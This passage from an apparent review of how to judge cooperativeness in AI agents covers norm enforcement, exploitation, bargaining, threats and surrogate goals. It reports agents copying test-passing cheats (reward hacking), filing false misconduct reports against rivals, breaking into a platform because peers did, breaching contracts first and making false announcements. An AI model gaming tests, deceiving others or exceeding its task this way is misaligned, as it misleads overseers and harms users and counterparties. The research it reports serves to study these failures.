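Recursive enforcement sustained sharing longer than the simpler rule, but humans received hardly any more beer because farmers refused so many productive trades. Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged about 6 per cent in the last twenty rounds. Farmers' commitments weakened, became conditional, or were displaced by notes about which seeds grew best, though few farmers became openly selfish.

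The speed of the collapse means little, since Chassang chose high rates of turnover and change to save computing costs. The norm is also unusually hard to sustain because it benefits outsiders at the farmers' expense, whereas a norm of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma makes a group of followers richer than a group of defectors. But the farmers could read one another's constitutions, which makes enforcement easier than usual. Chassang acknowledges that publishing a constitution does not prove that an agent consults it at every decision.

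Agents that cannot inspect each other's rules depend on reports of misconduct, which competitors can abuse. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents marketing products, competing as chatbots and fishing a shared lake, with half of each population prone to breaking the rules. Any report led to the accused agent's removal. In marketing and chatbot competition, rule-breakers filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Some of these rule-breakers had learned only to give bad advice and write insecure code, and had never been taught to file false reports. In the fishing simulation, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, because overfishing reduced their own catch. A better system kept a running estimate of each agent's reliability and increasingly penalised repeated false reports. At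 its best, it removed half as many honest agents while catching the same proportion of offenders.

### When the local norm is bad

Enforcement can sustain a harmful norm as well as a useful one. Wynn and colleagues note that a group can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule by punishing those who break it. A price-fixing cartel has all the parts of a norm, since its members expect high prices, watch for undercutting and punish it.

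*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly a group's practice can displace a written rule. Agents received programming problems, each with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put such agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

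Part of the rise came from telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before there was any cheat to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Seeing a cheat also had an effect. In a separate comparison, the rate was 44 per cent when the file contained no accepted cheat and 96 per cent when it contained one.

The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, or lacked a method until a teammate supplied one. Changing only the label on the cheat helps separate these explanations. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a method they knew the group had rejected.

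Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the proportion cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Where 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, it was 12 per cent at the end. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In a different experiment, however, agents who moved to a new problem within the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if they had not.

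Real agents have reasoned similarly. Chassang quotes one of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent read the same message board, judged the attack unethical and declined.

A definition that counts only conformity to the group would rate the first of these agents as more cooperative. It would also lower the rating of Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. One could reply that the written instruction was the real norm and the cheats breached it, but the definition would then need a way to choose between a written rule and the one a group follows in practice.

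Persuasion can shift a group's practice towards cooperation or away from it. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defection and placed it in a team of Llama models, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

### When two groups have different norms

Agents who follow good norms can still fail to cooperate if their norms differ. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one comes from a group in which the earlier arrival chooses the venue, and the other from a group in which the later arrival does. When the first friend arrives earlier, each believes the choice is their own, and they go to different concerts. When the first friend arrives later, each defers to the other, and they miss each other again. They do worse than two people who choose at random, and each thinks the other has broken a rule.

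In one way this is easier to resolve than a disagreement about fairness, because if both friends are equally likely to arrive first, either could adopt the other's norm and lose nothing. But they have to notice that their norms differ, and the models in *NormGym* were poor at learning from conduct that did not lead to their own punishment.

Enforcement makes the problem worse because a recursive enforcer refuses partners whose rules differ too much from its own. In Chassang's simulations, farmers still refused a significant share of trades late in the runs, when there was little sharing left to protect.

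Human societies handle some of these conflicts with rules about which norms apply where. Hadfield and colleagues give the example of the United States Constitution, which lets religious groups shun members for immodest dress but does not let them abuse children. An online marketplace could do the same for AI agents by posting rules that override those of their home groups. Agents that meet elsewhere would need another shared way to decide whose norms apply.

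### Does a norm need an outside standard?

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should fit into the changing norms of human societies, because fixed documents are not enough to guide them. On this view, cooperating largely means behaving appropriately for the setting. The best argument for it is that instructions are always incomplete. A retailer's purchasing agent may face thousands of decisions about suppliers that nobody foresaw, where people would fall back on shared expectations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that large numbers of agents that don't recognise norms could erode the informal understandings that people rely on.

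This argument is strongest for arbitrary norms, such as who chooses the concert, because no outside standard determines the answer and almost any shared answer is better than none. It is much weaker when a norm harms people who had no part in making it, such as a cartel's customers or the users of code that passes its tests by cheating. Approval from those who made the norm is then no evidence that the conduct is acceptable to the people it harms.

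Even supporters of the contextual view allow for judging norms. Hadfield and colleagues draw on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who is fair and well informed. Smith's moral person tries not to deserve blame, even when nobody would blame them. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that agents could adapt norms by contractualist reasoning, which judges a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. Either approach would count against Vaid's cheating agents, even though their teams had accepted the cheating.

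The drawback of an outside standard is that partners may not share it or be able to predict it. If every agent overrode local norms whenever its private judgement disagreed, the friends would again choose concerts by their own ideas of fairness. A narrow, public limit does less damage. An agent could follow local norms by default and depart from them only when they break a rule of the wider community or harm people outside the group. How it departs also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in the test, as its instructions allowed, and left the decision to someone with the authority to make it, rather than rewriting the test to suit its own view of the problem.

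## Resistance to exploitation as a criterion

An agent that follows norms relies on others to punish anyone who cheats it. A private negotiation may have no observers, in which case the agent has to protect itself. Under the resistance criterion, an agent is cooperative only if opponents cannot profit by exploiting it, which rules out an agent that always cooperates.

### Three measures of resistance

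One measure of resistance is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, which is the lowest average that any opponent can hold it to. Another is how far an opponent can get ahead of it. A third is exploitability, the amount an opponent can gain by departing from cooperation. In a long prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, the test agents score as follows per round:

| Agent | Payoff it can guarantee itself | Furthest it can fall behind | Most an opponent gains by departing from cooperation |
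|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperator | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defector | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat can finish 5 points behind, but over a long game this is almost nothing per round. No agent can guarantee itself more than 1 point per round, because its opponent might always defect. The always-defector therefore scores perfectly on the first two measures, although nobody gains anything by dealing with it. It does worse on the third, since an opponent earns 0 by cooperating with it and 1 by defecting. But the extortioner scores perfectly on all three, because its opponents can do no better than cooperate on its terms. Resistance to exploitation can therefore rule out agents such as the always-cooperator, but it cannot show that an agent is cooperative.

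Exploitability also depends on the strategies players start from. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measures how much one player could gain by switching strategy when everyone starts with the same one. This gain is zero exactly when the shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so the always-defector has zero exploitability on this measure. The extortioner is exploitable, because two extortioners earn 1 each and one that switched to constant cooperation would earn 1.91. The switch would also raise the other's payoff to 3.73, so high exploitability on this measure need not mean that anyone loses.

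In Bach or Stravinsky, a predictable agent cannot guarantee itself any payoff, because the other player can always go to the other concert. The agent can guarantee an average of 1.33 by choosing at random, with a one-in-three chance of going to Bach. But an opponent who stays away also earns nothing, so a low guarantee in this game indicates exposure to sabotage more than to exploitation. The gap between the players' payoffs is no better a guide, because a player who always insists on its preferred concert never earns less than the other player, but two such players never meet and both earn nothing.

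*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a stricter standard, under which an unexploitable agent never cooperates when its opponent defects. Tit-for-tat fails this standard because it cooperates in the first round, when its opponent may defect. The paper shows that programs able to read each other's code can meet the standard in a single round and still cooperate with each other, even if their code differs. But few companies would let a competitor's agent read their own agent's code, so most agents have to judge opponents by their behaviour.

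### Partners and rivals

In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) classify most well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as either partners or rivals. A partner earns the full reward for mutual cooperation when it plays a copy of itself, and any opponent that makes it earn less than that reward also earns less than that reward. A rival never earns less than its opponent.

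Generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate just under one third is a partner, because an always-defector outscores it but would earn more by cooperating. The always-defector and the extortioner are rivals. The always-cooperator is neither, because a defector earns 5 against it, which is more than the defector would earn by cooperating and more than the always-cooperator earns.

Whether it matters that an agent scores lower than its opponent depends on what the owner wants. In a ten-round match, an always-defector beats tit-for-tat 14 points to 9. If a second tit-for-tat player joins and all three play each other, the tit-for-tat players average 19.5 points a match and the defector still averages 14. Murase and Baek report that rival strategies do well in head-to-head matches and small populations, and partner strategies do well in large populations. A company with one competitor may therefore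 prefer a rival strategy, while a company that deals with thousands of others has little reason to care if a few of them score higher than it does.

Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival if the game never ends and nobody makes a mistake. If the game may end, a partner must risk cooperating first, which a rival cannot do. Mistakes create a deeper conflict. An agent must forgive accidental defections to restore cooperation and punish deliberate ones to avoid falling behind, but it can't tell them apart.

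An agent that remembers only the last round cannot do both. Let *f* be the probability that it cooperates after its opponent has cheated it, and *m* the probability that it cooperates after it has cheated its opponent. A rival must also defect whenever both players have just defected, or an opponent that always defects would get ahead. Another opponent might cooperate only in the round after both have defected. Each time it cooperates, the agent cheats it once, and it then cheats the agent *m*/(1 − *f*) times on average before both defect again. The opponent gets ahead if this number is above 1, so a rival needs *f* + *m* to be at most 1.

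Suppose two copies of such an agent are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, both cooperate with probability *fm*, and both defect with probability (1 − *f*)(1 − *m*), which equals *fm* + 1 − (*f* + *m*). Because *f* + *m* is at most 1, the second probability is at least as large as the first. If neither happens, one copy has again defected alone and the same probabilities apply. A mistake is therefore at least as likely to end in mutual defection as in renewed cooperation. Mutual defection lasts until the next mistake, after which the same probabilities apply. Over a long game, the copies spend at least as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation, so the agent is not a partner.

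### Friendly rivals

An agent with a longer memory can be both a partner and a rival even when players occasionally make mistakes. Murase and Baek call strategies that achieve this friendly rivals, and searched by computer for ones that never choose at random. Of the 65,536 non-random strategies that respond to the last two rounds, 8 are friendly rivals. With three rounds of memory, there are about 7 trillion friendly rivals, but they make up only about one in 2.6 million strategies.

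One of these, CAPRI, is named after its five rules. It maintains mutual cooperation, accepts one round of punishment after its own mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, helps recover cooperation if either player cooperates after mutual defection, and defects in every other situation. If one of two CAPRI agents defects by mistake, it cooperates in the next round while the other defects. Each earns 5 over these two rounds instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating. Both then cooperate again, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating.

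Remembering a third round prevents a trick that would defeat the same rules with a two-round memory. An opponent could defect, accept its punishment and then defect again. An agent that remembered two rounds would see only its own defection followed by its opponent's, as if it had defected by mistake and been punished, so it would cooperate again. An agent that remembers three rounds also sees the opponent's original defection, so it stops cooperating.

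A friendly rival can resist exploitation by opponents that remember any number of rounds. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that partners that respond to an opponent's last few moves can sustain cooperation with opponents that have longer memories. In this game, then, an agent does not need to be as sophisticated as its opponent to resist exploitation.

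Some friendly rivals exploit agents that fail to defend themselves. If CAPRI defects by accident and its partner does not punish it, it defects in nearly every later round, so a single mistake is enough for it to start exploiting an always-cooperator. Murase and Baek wanted this feature because it stops always-cooperators from spreading by chance. About 60 per cent of the friendly rivals with three-round memories have it. The rest earn no more than the always-cooperators they meet, which shows that an agent can be fully resistant to exploitation without exploiting anyone.

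CAPRI did well in simulated populations across a wide range of conditions, but the researchers had added it to those populations themselves. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, acknowledge that, despite its theoretical advantages, it is unclear whether such strategies would evolve. An agent that learns by trial and error may likewise never find such a rare strategy.

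### Graded refusal

CAPRI is defined for games in which it is clear which move is cooperative. This may be unclear in a negotiation, where one party may consider a demand exploitative and the other consider it fair. An agent that refused every offer it considered unfair would lose many good deals, while one that accepted them all would encourage others to ask for more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes a compromise in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. Suppose the agent thinks (12,12) is fair, and both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. It should refuse (11,13), because accepting would reward the other side for a self-serving idea of fairness. But it can accept (10,11), which leaves both sides better off than no agreement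 and still gives the other side less than 12.

The same principle works with probabilities when one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a version with 10 units to divide. If the agent regards 5 as fair and the other side demands 6, the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The other side can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than its fair share. For larger demands, the probability of acceptance has to be lower:

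| Other side demands | Agent accepts with probability just under | Other side expects just under | Agent expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

Yudkowsky would reduce the probability of accepting slightly more for each larger demand, so that the other side does worse the more it asks for. If an honest opponent believes that 6 is fair, about five deals in six still go through, whereas strictly refusing anything below 5 would lose them all. Resisting in this way lowers the agent's expected payoff to 3.33, from the 4 it would get by always accepting, which is worthwhile only if others know about the rule and moderate their demands.

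Graded refusal also works in Bach or Stravinsky, where neither choice is obviously the cooperative one. Suppose the second player thinks taking turns is fair, which would give the first player an average of 3, but the first player goes to Bach every evening. The second player can choose at random each evening, going to Bach just under three-quarters of the time and to Stravinsky otherwise. The first player then averages just under 3 and gains nothing by insisting on Bach. The second player averages about 0.75, less than the 1 they would get by always giving in. As Stastny and colleagues' argument about flexible agents implies, the players have to waste some evenings to remove the incentive to be stubborn.

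The rule needs a standard of fairness, which Yudkowsky assumes the agent already has. The rule also depends on the other side's alternatives. A seller who can make the same excessive demand of one buyer after another, without losing anything, will soon find one who accepts, even if every buyer follows the rule. Yudkowsky says that the agent must take these repeated chances into account when it works out whether an unfair demand would benefit the other side.

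A commenter on the post, Stuart, suggested giving each side the share that the other thinks it deserves. If one party considers an equal split fair and the other thinks it should get 6, the first gets 4, the second gets 5, and they throw away the remaining unit. The first party does better than the 3.33 it could expect from graded refusal, and the second does no worse. But each party's share depends only on the other's idea of fairness, so either could reduce the other's share without losing anything itself. Other commenters objected that a party could do this out of spite or as a threat. With graded refusal, an agent that punishes the other side also gives up something itself.

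Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, includes Yudkowsky's proposal among ways to limit the damage when agents commit themselves to incompatible demands.

### Cooperative with copies, exploited by others

An agent can cooperate well with copies of itself and still be easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies to capture territory. Each year, players earned a point for every supply centre they held beyond the number of military units they had, so everyone could gain by disarming. GPT-4 achieved the best results when playing with copies of itself.

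The researchers then replaced one of the players with an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until the others had disarmed enough, or three years had passed, and then switched to a program trained for conquest. Near the end it disarmed to collect its points. Even a single exploiter profited from the models' cooperation. The models disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to their attackers. Mukobi and colleagues called them "extremely dovish and credulous". All the models are now old, but the experiment shows why a test should include an opponent that cooperates at first and attacks later. Such a test still gives only a minimum estimate of how exploitable the models are, because a better exploiter might gain more.

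More recent models can also be vulnerable. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), groups of five agents announced their intentions and then acted, over ten rounds. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they earn 3 each if everyone orders the cheap one and only 2 each if everyone orders the expensive one. Five copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick nearly always ordered the cheap meal and averaged 2.99, almost the best possible result for the group. Five copies of GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 each.

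When a single Llama agent joined four copies of GPT-5.2, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It could have earned about 2 a round by ordering the expensive meal, but the gap persisted through all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' promises to order the cheap meal as commitments, and that GPT and Claude did not treat announcements as binding. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after the others had made their promises, which supports this explanation.

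GPT and Claude may not have singled Llama out, because they also ordered the expensive meal when they played each other. At first they promised to order the cheap one, but within a few rounds they announced their real intentions. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness then rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although neither had become more cooperative. Llama's losses also depended on the game. The gaps were much smaller in the other five games, where following someone's announcement transferred less to agents that broke their word.

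### Resisting exploitation and refraining from it

An agent that resists exploitation may still exploit others. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested models for both tendencies in simulated catering contracts, where a customer and a supplier took turns paying and delivering over eleven weeks. The models were simply told to maximise their own payoff.

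The models dealt with two kinds of program. A conditional complier kept to the contract until the other side breached it, and then stopped dealing. An exploiter never paid or delivered anything. The table shows how often each agent was the first to breach a contract with a conditional complier, and what it earned from an exploiter. It also includes the programs' own results, along with those of an unconditional complier, which kept to the contract whatever happened:

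| Agent | First to breach, as customer | First to breach, as supplier | Payoff as customer of an exploiter | Payoff as supplier to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional complier | 0% | 3% | 55 | −28 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 3% | 144 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% | 128 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% | 146 | −11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% | 143 | 0 |
| Exploiter | 100% | 100% | 200 | 0 |

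Customers started with 200, so an exploiter that paid nothing kept all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol protected itself about as well as the conditional complier, but as a customer it breached first in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Claude Opus 5 breached most often as a supplier and was the slowest to stop supplying customers who did not pay, so it was prone both to exploiting others and to being exploited. Baumann's agent that gives half weight to its partner's payoff is an extreme case of this combination, because it defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

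Some of the suppliers' breaches were probably mistakes. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the suppliers'. Bad luck explains little of the suppliers' breaching, since the conditional complier faced the same spoiled ingredients and lost deliveries but breached in only 3 per cent of games as a supplier. The models also breached about as often when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

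Among the programs, retaliation removed most of the profit from cheating. A supplier that delivered nothing earned 145 from a customer who paid regardless, but only 56 from one who stopped paying after a breach. Honouring the contract earned about 50 in both cases. Retaliation could not deter a breach at the very end, when there was no business left to withdraw. As a customer of the conditional complier, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 366 on average, while a customer that kept to the contract finished with 344.

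When models were told in the prompt not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same party again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent of games, and the models' payoffs fell too. An owner who asks an agent only to maximise its payoff is likely to get some protection against exploiters, because it raises the payoff. Restraint mainly benefits the other side, so an owner has less reason to ask for it unless trading partners or courts can penalise breaches.

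## Which criteria help to avoid destructive conflict

An agent that resists exploitation must sometimes refuse a deal, and when two such agents both refuse, they may end up in a fight that neither wanted. Suppose two AI agents dispute a resource worth 10 to either of them. If they fight, each loses 2 and has an even chance of winning the whole resource, so each can expect 5 − 2 = 3. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 3. The fight is a costly conflict, an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of shared resources as conflicts in this sense.

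Intelligent agents may fight even when a settlement would suit them all better. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of why rational states go to war, and Clifton extends it to highly capable AI systems. The parties may hide how strong or determined they are, be unable to bind themselves to a settlement, or commit to incompatible demands. They may also have preferences, such as spite, that make conflict seem less bad to them.

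### Private information

Suppose the second agent is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. A strong agent expects 8 − 2 = 6 from fighting and refuses anything less. A weak one expects nothing and accepts almost any offer. The first agent can demand 4, which either opponent would accept, or nearly all of the 10, which only a weak one would accept. If it thinks strong and weak opponents are equally likely, it expects about 5 from the larger demand, because a weak opponent would give it nearly 10 and it expects nothing from fighting a strong one. It therefore makes the larger demand and fights half the time.

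Kindness helps here. The smaller demand earns the agent's owner 1 less on average but leaves the opponent with 6 instead of 3, so an agent that gives its opponent's payoff at least a third of the weight of its own prefers the smaller demand. An agent that put avoiding waste first would make the same choice. Resistance to exploitation doesn't help, because the danger is in asking for too much. A rigid idea of fairness can do harm, because an agent that insisted on an equal split would have to fight every strong opponent.

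The two sides could settle if they could prove their strength to each other. Sometimes the possibility of proof is enough, because strong agents reveal their strength and others then infer that agents who stay silent are weak. But proof may also expose a vulnerability that the other side could attack. Clifton suggests that AI agents could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report only the information needed for the bargain. A norm of mutual inspection would support this, if agents could verify that the copies were genuine.

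An agent may also be wrong about what the other side has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported a nuclear launch. Petrov judged the report a false alarm, whereas a strict reciprocator would have retaliated. Forgiveness can end a feud in a repeated game, but it comes too late if the first retaliation is catastrophic.

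Automation makes such errors harder to stop. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also describe an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system.

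### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two agents who know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose they are equally strong today, but next year the second will have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight. The first agent would then expect to gain nothing by fighting, so the second could leave it with almost nothing. The first agent therefore does better by fighting now, unless the second promises to leave it more than it would expect to gain from fighting today and cannot break that promise after growing stronger. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's rising power helped cause the First World War in this way.

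Reciprocity solves many commitment problems, but it depends on the parties meeting again with enough power to retaliate. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that nations would fight a nuclear war only once. They describe disarmament as an alternative, in which each side gives up some of its options in small steps that the other can verify. The steps must be arranged so that neither side gains by stopping early, which is not always possible.

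Norms help when outsiders will punish a broken promise. But this protection can fail suddenly. In simulations that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, players on a social network learned of defections from their neighbours. As conditions gradually changed, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank abruptly from everyone to no one.

Wanting efficient outcomes adds little, because both sides already prefer a settlement and lack only a way to rely on it. Kindness can replace enforcement if it is strong enough. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent will keep a promise to cooperate if it gives its partner's payoff at least two thirds as much weight as its own. Strict resistance to exploitation makes the problem worse, because an agent that never risks being cheated cannot take the first step in disarmament.

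### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the demands are incompatible.

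Destructive conflict can occur even when both players choose sensibly. In uneven Bach or Stravinsky, the first player earns 4 by insisting on Bach if the other gives way, 2 by giving way if the other insists, and nothing otherwise. Insisting is therefore better on average if the chance that the other will give way is above one third. The same threshold applies to the second player, so if each puts that chance at one half, both will insist and earn nothing.

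*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that the problem can persist even if agents can read each other's code. Suppose two owners send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and each prefers a different time. An owner may expect the other's assistant to demand its favourite time but give way to a program that never yields. The owner's best response is then to submit such a program. If both owners reason like this, neither assistant yields and the meeting does not take place. Reading each other's code does not help the assistants, because the owners chose the programs before the assistants met.

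Rigid fairness makes destructive conflict more likely, because two agents with different impartial rules can each refuse the other's proposal on principle. Resistance to exploitation can have the same effect if an agent treats every unwelcome demand as an attempt to exploit it. Several agreements may be efficient, so agents that both want efficiency can still disagree about which one to choose. A shared norm settles that choice, even if the norm is arbitrary, provided both agents recognise that it applies. Kindness lowers the stakes because a kind agent is less attached to the agreement it prefers, but this only helps if the two agents do not both give way.

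### Spite and unforgivingness

A spiteful agent values the other side's losses. Suppose each agent in the original dispute, where a fight is worth 3 to both, subtracts *s* times the other's payoff from its own. It then accepts a share of the 10 only if that share is at least (3 + 7*s*)/(1 + *s*):

| Weight on the other's loss, *s* | Smallest share each accepts | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|
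| 0 | 3 | From 3–7 to 7–3 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | From 4.33–5.67 to 5.67–4.33 |
| 1 | 5 | Only 5–5 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | None |

Mild spite makes conflict more likely because it leaves fewer acceptable divisions, so a small misjudgement about the other side can cause a fight. Above *s* = 1, no division suits both agents better than fighting. The fight is then Pareto-efficient by their own standards, so a definition of cooperativeness based on efficiency does not rule it out. Kindness has the opposite effect. If both agents add a quarter of the other's payoff to their own, each will accept a share as small as 1.67.

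An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. Two unforgiving agents with different favourites behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but expects milder versions to increase the risk of conflict from every other cause. Risk-seeking preferences would also increase it, because they make an uncertain fight more attractive than a guaranteed share.

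Training could produce spite without anyone intending it. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up 1 point to make its opponent lose 2. A test of resistance creates the same incentive if it measures how far an agent falls behind its opponent, but not if it measures what the opponent gains by cheating. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other reasons a taste for harm may have evolved in people, including its value in punishing others and signalling a willingness to fight. The group is now studying how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

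### How often to give in to threats

Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out an act that leaves the target 10 worse off and itself 1 worse off. The threatener would rather avoid this loss, but its programming or its concern for its reputation makes it follow through. If the target concedes with probability *c*, the threatener's expected gain is 4*c* − (1 − *c*), or 5*c* − 1, so it benefits from making the threat when the target concedes more than 20 per cent of the time.

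If the threatener knows how often the target concedes and threatens only when it pays, the results are:

| Target concedes | Threatener's expected gain from a threat | Threats that end in harm | Target's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | No threats made | 0 |
| 19% of the time | −0.05 | No threats made | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.25 | 75% | 8.5 |
| 50% of the time | 1.5 | 50% | 7 |
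| Always | 4 | None | 4 |

The worst policy is to concede just often enough to make threats profitable. Above the 20 per cent threshold, the less often the target concedes, the more threats the threatener carries out. An owner who makes an agent slightly firmer may therefore increase the harm it suffers.

An agent that always concedes avoids the harmful act but loses 4 each time, and the threatener can repeat the demand without losing anything. Three demands take 12 from the target, more than the 10 it would have lost by refusing once. Unconditional kindness leads to this result. Under the criterion of resistance to exploitation, the agent should instead refuse, or use graded refusal, which here means conceding less than 20 per cent of the time.

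A policy of refusing threats deters only threateners who know about it, believe it and respond to incentives. A spiteful one may enjoy carrying out the threat. If a share *m* of potential threateners would go ahead regardless, an agent that always refuses loses 10*m* on average. An agent that always concedes attracts threats from all of them and loses 4 to each, even if none returns. Refusing is therefore better on average when *m* is below 40 per cent, but it risks the loss of 10, and that risk may matter more than the average if the harm is irreversible.

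### Surrogate goals

A target may be able to make the threats it refuses harmless without changing how often it concedes. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra goal that means nothing to its owner, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless a business owner leaves the local market. The owner tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, and the owner loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat.

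In the numerical example, a threatener facing a target that concedes half the time expects to gain 1.5. A surrogate goal leaves that gain unchanged but reduces the target's expected loss from 7 to 2, because the target now loses only the 4 it hands over when it concedes. Nobody has to decide whether the demand is fair or how often the target should concede.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent treats threats against it the same as threats against the original goal. This is hard to ensure, because the agent has an incentive to ignore a threat that would not harm its owner, and a threatener who suspects this will go back to the original threat. Even if the agent treats both threats alike, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The owner could encourage the harmless threat by making the agent concede less often to the harmful one, but this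 would backfire if the threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) adds that a threatener may have private reasons for preferring one threat, such as the reaction of third parties. The owner then cannot be sure of directing threats to the surrogate goal without making the threatener better or worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models from 2023 and 2024 could treat surrogate and ordinary threats alike. A prompt that explained the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better: the model checked for a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answered the translated version in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. Training a model on suitable examples worked about as well but had more side effects. When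 money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to threats, choices changed by about 9 percentage points in trained models and by 1 to 5 in models using the three-step method.

Before adding any surrogate goal, the researchers had to correct two habits in the models. Some models never gave in to threats, so there was nothing to test. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a rival's threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this weakness would invite demands from anybody. The experiment tested only how the target responds to threats, so it did not show that real threateners would choose the harmless threat.

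### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as without the change, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two parties about to fight over the resource worth 10 could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. Each would then expect 5 instead of 3, even if they could not have agreed on a fair division.

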